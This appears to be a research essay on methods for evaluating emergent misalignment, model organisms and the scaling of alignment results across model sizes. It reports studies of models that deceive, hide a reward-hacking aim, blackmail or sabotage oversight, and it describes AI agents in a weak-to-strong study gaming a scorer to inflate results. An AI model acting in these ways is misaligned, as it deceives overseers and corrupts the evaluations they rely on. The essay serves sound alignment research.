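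Repetition can make harmless training look harmful. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post about a student project, Hao and Andrews (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on five ordinary datasets covering medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They asked each copy the 48 questions fixed in advance, 15 times each, and judged the answers with the standard method. Several copies appeared misaligned on some types of question.

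When the researchers read the flagged answers, they found that many did not show a general change in character. The model trained on fiction replied to serious questions with rambling stories. In a related experiment, models trained to produce database queries or structured data answered ordinary users in those formats. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, apparently because it didn't know better. Its lack of knowledge was counted as bad values, which is the reverse of the error in which a model seems safe because it is incapable.

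Hao and Andrews then told the judge what each model had been trained on and asked it to count only general misalignment. The rates fell, leaving what they call "trace amounts" for the finance and fiction models on certain questions. The new instructions may also have made the judge miss some real cases, because an answer can repeat the style of the training data and still be dangerous. One copy trained to write in capitals encouraged a user to take much more of a sedative. The researchers checked samples by hand but did not measure how often the judge agreed with human readers.

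Betley replied that the original judge instructions had been tuned and checked by hand for GPT-4o. They included a category for irrelevant code, which makes sense only for models trained on code. Betley also argued that the problem matters less for showing that emergent misalignment exists, because a researcher can look for a few unmistakable examples. It matters much more for claims that one model is more misaligned than another, since the difference might come entirely from answers that repeat the training topic. Most studies of small models make such comparisons.

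### Broader tests

Later researchers have changed the questions and the scoring. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 prompts and a stricter definition of misalignment that required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They also read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model before calling it misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power seeking, and used them to compare a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code.

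*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces the most thorough of these tests, called EMERGE. It has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and scores each behaviour by its own rules. It leaves out items on the same subject as a model's training data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests for malware. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, the paper also includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. These controls barely changed, which is good evidence that the harmful answers caused most of the measured effect.

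The eight original questions were a reasonable guide to overall severity. Across 104 combinations of model and dataset, the misalignment rate on these questions correlated at 0.84 with EMERGE's average. The questions were much less useful for identifying which behaviours had changed. In 68% of the pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on EMERGE's scale. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

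That scale measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so the figures can look larger than the underlying changes. In Gemma-3-4B, the only model in the study with fewer than 7 billion parameters, deception rose by 0.58 on this scale. Models gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before training, so this corresponds to a rise of about 17 to 31 percentage points. Gemma also lost almost 6 points on capability tests, and its share of coherent answers fell by 17 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability. Each combination had only one training run.

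### What a trained-in failure can show

A model organism is most useful for checking whether a measurement works, because the researcher knows what the model learned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models while hiding this aim. If an auditing method misses that aim, researchers know the method has failed. Researchers can test measures of internal change in the same way, using the copies trained on different amounts of bad medical advice.

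Model organisms can also help researchers explain how a failure works. Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in Qwen-14B with a single rank-1 adapter, an addition to one layer that can push the model's activations only along one direction. The resulting model gave misaligned answers up to 21.5% of the time, and over 99.5% of its answers were coherent. A change this simple is much easier to examine than an update to billions of parameters.

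Wang and colleagues at OpenAI analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. One feature was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, these results are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

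Remedies for misalignment are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a faster recovery in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training did not bring it back.

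But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and harmful training could misalign the model again. A fair comparison of remedies needs examples of similar length and style, and a control that gets the same amount of unrelated training.

### What it cannot show

The misalignment rate in a model organism is weak evidence of how often the failure would arise by accident, because researchers choose the training data to produce it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, separately on each of the same three kinds of harmful advice, but made half of the training data ordinary chat. Only one of the six models was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. A developer's data would usually contain a far larger share of ordinary material.

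More natural causes of misalignment have also produced less consistent effects. Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people and found broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. These models showed severe misalignment on some tests, but their rates of misalignment were not consistently high across all tests.

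Removing a trained-in failure does not show that the same remedy would work on a natural one. Training in a failure with a few hundred harmful examples or a single small adapter may leave the model's earlier good behaviour largely intact, so a remedy only has to undo a recent change. A natural failure might come from pretraining or a long period of reinforcement learning and be harder to separate from useful abilities. The same doubt applies to the safety gains that Saha and colleagues measured after removing their models' safety training.

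Researchers could test this by applying the same several remedies to two models of similar size, one with a trained-in failure and one that already had it. Gemma-2-2B would be a good candidate for the second, because even without any harmful training it lied often enough for Chen and colleagues to study. If the remedies ranked in the same order on both models, the trained-in version would be a reasonable substitute for the natural one, at least for that failure.

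## Whether small-model results hold in larger models

Most researchers who train small models want to learn about larger ones. A result can carry over in three ways: the training can have an effect at both sizes, the effect can have the same sign, and competing methods can rank in the same order. A result can carry over in one of these ways but not the next.

Chen and colleagues' recipes improved behaviour in both the small models and models up to 4.7 times larger. Each larger model received only one method, so the experiment could not show whether the methods would rank the same at both sizes. Li found that rankings changed with size, as did Mahadik and colleagues.

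In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma models of 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to be less sycophantic. In their simplest method, a model answers a multiple-choice question normally, and SFT then teaches it to give the same answer when the user favours a wrong option. This helped across the models and always did at least as well as SFT on answers from an older model.

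DPO, though, worked extremely well on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma but was the worst method on Gemini. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a badly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the reversal. Gemini and Gemma also differed in their earlier training, so the reversal may have little to do with size.

### Testing for a change with size

Suppose an effect is significant in a large model but not in a small one. It is tempting to conclude that the effect appears only at scale, but the two estimates may hardly differ. To find out, a researcher has to run the same comparison at each size and test the difference between the effects, which statisticians call an interaction:

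$$I = \Delta_{\text{large}}-\Delta_{\text{small}}, \qquad \text{SE}(I)=\sqrt{\text{SE}(\Delta_{\text{large}})^2+\text{SE}(\Delta_{\text{small}})^2}$$

The second formula assumes that the errors at the two sizes are independent. Each standard error should include variation between training seeds as well as between test items.

The table shows an invented experiment at four sizes.

| Parameters | Effect in points | Standard error | Significant alone |
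|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 2.5 | No |
| 3 billion | 6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 9 billion | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 27 billion | 7 | 2.5 | Yes |

The experiment gives strong evidence of an effect but almost none about whether it depends on model size. The average effect is 5.5 points, with a standard error of 1.25. The effects in the largest and smallest models differ by 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is well within chance. A line through all four estimates rises by 0.8 points each time the model triples in size, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 3.0. These results don't support the claim that the effect emerges at 3 billion parameters, which someone reading only the last column might report.

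Detecting an interaction between training and model size takes far more data than detecting the effect of training in one model. If training has half as large an effect in one model as in another, detecting that difference takes about eight times as much data from each model as detecting the larger effect.

Whether a result holds in a larger model can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose training raises the log-odds of a good answer by 1 in two models. If the small model starts at 50%, it gains 23 percentage points, while a larger one that starts at 95% gains only 3. The effect differs greatly between the models in percentage points but is the same in log-odds, so the researcher should choose the scale in advance. A finding that training raises one model's score and lowers the other's is more robust, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can turn a loss into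 a gain.

### A change of sign in 2022

The best-known case of an effect reversing with model size comes from an early Anthropic experiment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on human preferences and averaged their accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. When the prompts contained no worked examples, preference training lowered the average in small models but raised it in models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. They warned that extrapolating from small models alone could lead to the wrong conclusion.

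The test format and the source of the human feedback may both have contributed. Some of the tests listed the answer options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers in it resembled what the largest models would write. Small models had to move further from their usual output to learn from them.

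This change was in the side effects of alignment training on capability, and it may not apply to current small models. Saha and colleagues' safety training left the MMLU scores of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters almost unchanged. Those models had far more pretraining than small models did in 2022, and the training method was also different, so it is hard to say which difference prevented the loss in capability.

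### Effects that grow or shrink

Later studies have found trends in both directions. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped larger models less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the trained model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. This may be partly because the reward model was much smaller than the largest trained model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the gains also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

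*HAL* (2026) trained models to converse more like people, and a model's size seemed to matter less to its improvement than its starting score. The human-likeness score rose in models of various families and sizes. The largest gains came in a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which both started with relatively high scores, whereas a ceiling effect would have made gains smaller in models that started high.

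Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code grows with model size, at least among the largest models tested. Schreiber and Goldstein measured it in 13 models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant effect with both training seeds.

The correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, and it depends mostly on the models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study of models between 1 and 32 billion parameters that found a nonsignificant trend in the opposite direction. The models also came from different families, so the correlation could partly reflect differences in their earlier training rather than size. Still, the result is a reason for caution about null findings, because the near-zero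 effects at 4 and 8 billion parameters did not mean that a model eighty times larger was safe.

The training data affects what researchers can learn from a small model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, even the smallest models became misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size was 0.90. Researchers testing only a small model would have found the effect but underestimated how large it could become in larger models.

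### Settings tuned at one size

A method can seem to depend on model size because the researchers tuned it at only one size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to limit what a model learns from harmful examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chat training, the researchers taught models about a context, named with an invented word, in which AI systems may behave badly. They then trained the models on risky advice, with a system prompt that placed them in that context, and tested them without the prompt.

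At 120 billion parameters, the method cut the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21% and broader misalignment from 41% to 17%, compared with a model that received the same system prompts but no documents about the special context. The method did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced broader misalignment but had little effect on risky advice.

The method thus worked best at the middle size, the only one for which O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the settings. More documents did not always help either. At 120 billion parameters, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher again with 1.8 billion:

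| Tokens of documents | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million, original run | 21% | 17% |
| 300 million, new run with new documents | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

The two runs with 300 million tokens differ by 5 and 2 points, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. The rise at 1.8 billion is larger than this variation. If the best amount of data changes with model size, then a comparison that uses the same amount for every model can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data.

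Orderings are sensitive to settings even before size changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a pretraining dataset. One version gave better results at one learning rate, and the other did at a slightly higher rate. They explain this with an approximation for the change in validation loss after one training step:

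$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ are the gradients of the training and validation losses, and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. When $\eta$ is tiny, the first term dominates, and the dataset whose gradient points in a more useful direction is better. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature term can reverse the ranking of the datasets.

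Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small model at a far lower learning rate than usual. Its ranking of 23 datasets then correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model that they had tuned separately for each dataset. Alignment researchers can't simply copy this method, because DPO with a tiny learning rate may hardly change how a model behaves. The more direct remedy is to tune every method separately at every model size, which takes much more compute.

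### Performance gap recovered

In weak-to-strong research, a small model labels the training examples for a larger one. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual measure of success, performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

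Here $w$ is the small teacher's score, $s$ is the score of the large student trained on the teacher's labels, and $c$ is the score of the same student trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

PGR rose with student size on language tasks, but on chess puzzles, a larger student with the same teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap. Predicting which answers people prefer is the closest of the three tasks to alignment training, and PGR on that task almost never exceeded 20%.

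PGR becomes unstable when the gap is small. Suppose the gap is 5 points and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The numerator, $s-w$, then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and dividing by 5 gives an uncertainty of about 0.4 in PGR. A measured value of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from no recovery to complete recovery. This calculation treats the gap as exactly known, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points, which makes the distribution of PGR very skewed. With a 30-point gap, the same errors in the numerator would add an uncertainty of only 0.07.

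Small gaps occur in practice. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one student trained on correct labels scored only 7.4% on GSM8K, so the gap was at most 7.4 points. For another pair of models, the teacher outperformed the supposed ceiling on two tests, which makes PGR meaningless. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses plain accuracy for its main results because the differences in PGR between teachers were uninformative.

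PGR can also fall as the student model gets larger, even if its score improves. If the teacher scores 60%, a small student that scores 67% with a ceiling of 70% has a PGR of 0.7, and a larger student that scores 78% with a ceiling of 90% has a PGR of 0.6. Reporting the teacher, student and ceiling scores avoids this confusion.

### The April 2026 weak-to-strong study

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues searched for better weak-to-strong methods using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

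The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks with the same two models. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code. A method can therefore fail to transfer to a new task even when model size stays the same.

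The test on a larger model used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tried on Sonnet.

The method corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own predictions. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better and is right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 2.3 to 1 for A. If the untrained student's odds are 9 to 1 for B, the combined odds are almost 4 to 1 for B, and the method largely reverses the label. If the student's odds are only 1.1 to 1 for B, the combined odds are still about 2 to 1 for A, so the student mostly learns from the teacher's original label.

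Wen and colleagues think their experiment on the production data went wrong because the larger model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose A or B with a single token. Letting the model reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

One trial isn't enough to tell whether the approach works at scale. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so even a clear failure would not show that size was the cause. The post reports the gain in points but not how much room there was for improvement, so the gain is hard to compare with the earlier PGR of 0.78. A result within the noise is also compatible with a modest benefit.

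The small-model result probably also overstates how well the methods work. The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, and some picked random seeds that happened to score well or used the scores to work out the correct labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but picking the best of many scores still biases the result upward, as in Chen and colleagues' search. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence because the agents did not develop the methods on those tasks.

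Searching on small models can also reject good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed in this study, but Wen and colleagues suggest these methods might work on more capable models.

### Alignment documents in a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tried to scale up the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues. Its paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same amount of their documents about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

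The three versions came out in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, perhaps partly because all three versions already scored much higher. The differences were even smaller on the questions that no one had written documents for.

The chat tests covered behaviour such as deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight. The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The version trained on good behaviour did better on blackmail, while the one trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the version trained without the documents on every chat test. Without the bad-behaviour condition, readers might have credited the good examples for that improvement. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may have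 made alignment more salient to the model.

The agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks and may cheat or hide what it has done, showed no consistent benefit. The three versions' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

### Separating the causes

It would be easy to read this as an alignment effect that disappears at scale, but much else differed between the two experiments.

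| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens |
| Timing | From the start, or near the end of pretraining | After pretraining |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, including safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
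| Tests | Two-option questions | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks |

The best-supported explanation is how much the tests differed from the training documents. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents, even though the models and their training stayed the same. Tice and colleagues did not run comparable chat or agentic tests, and they note that their models lacked the abilities needed for realistic agentic tests. The small model might have shown no benefit on those tests either, which would mean the original finding only ever applied to tests similar to the documents.

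The training stage is a less likely cause. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of documents only at the end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO. The rate was 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many tokens of documents, spread throughout pretraining. This also suggests that a few hundred million tokens can be enough to affect multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't show that they are enough to change behaviour in conversations, or in a model with much more pretraining.

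Later reinforcement learning could have overwhelmed the documents' influence. In OpenAI's experiment, scores on almost all the chat tests improved during that stage, and this improvement had a larger effect than the choice of documents. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour when later training disturbs them, and that this tendency strengthens with size. It is unclear whether a large model would therefore retain what it learned from the documents, or revert to what it learned earlier because the documents were only a small, late change.

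The content of the documents probably matters as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the written specification for the models' behaviour, then gave them alignment fine-tuning. This substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Midtraining can therefore affect agentic behaviour, at least with different documents and when alignment training follows.

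OpenAI did not put a smaller model through the same process, so the effect of scale remains untested. A direct test would train three versions of both a small and a large model, one with good documents, one with bad documents and one with neither, and run the same chat tests before and after reinforcement learning. If the documents had no effect on the small model's chat behaviour at either point, distance from the training questions would be the likelier explanation. If they had an effect that later vanished in both models, reinforcement learning would be the likelier cause. Scale would be the leading explanation only if the effect survived in the small model and was reliably smaller in the large one.
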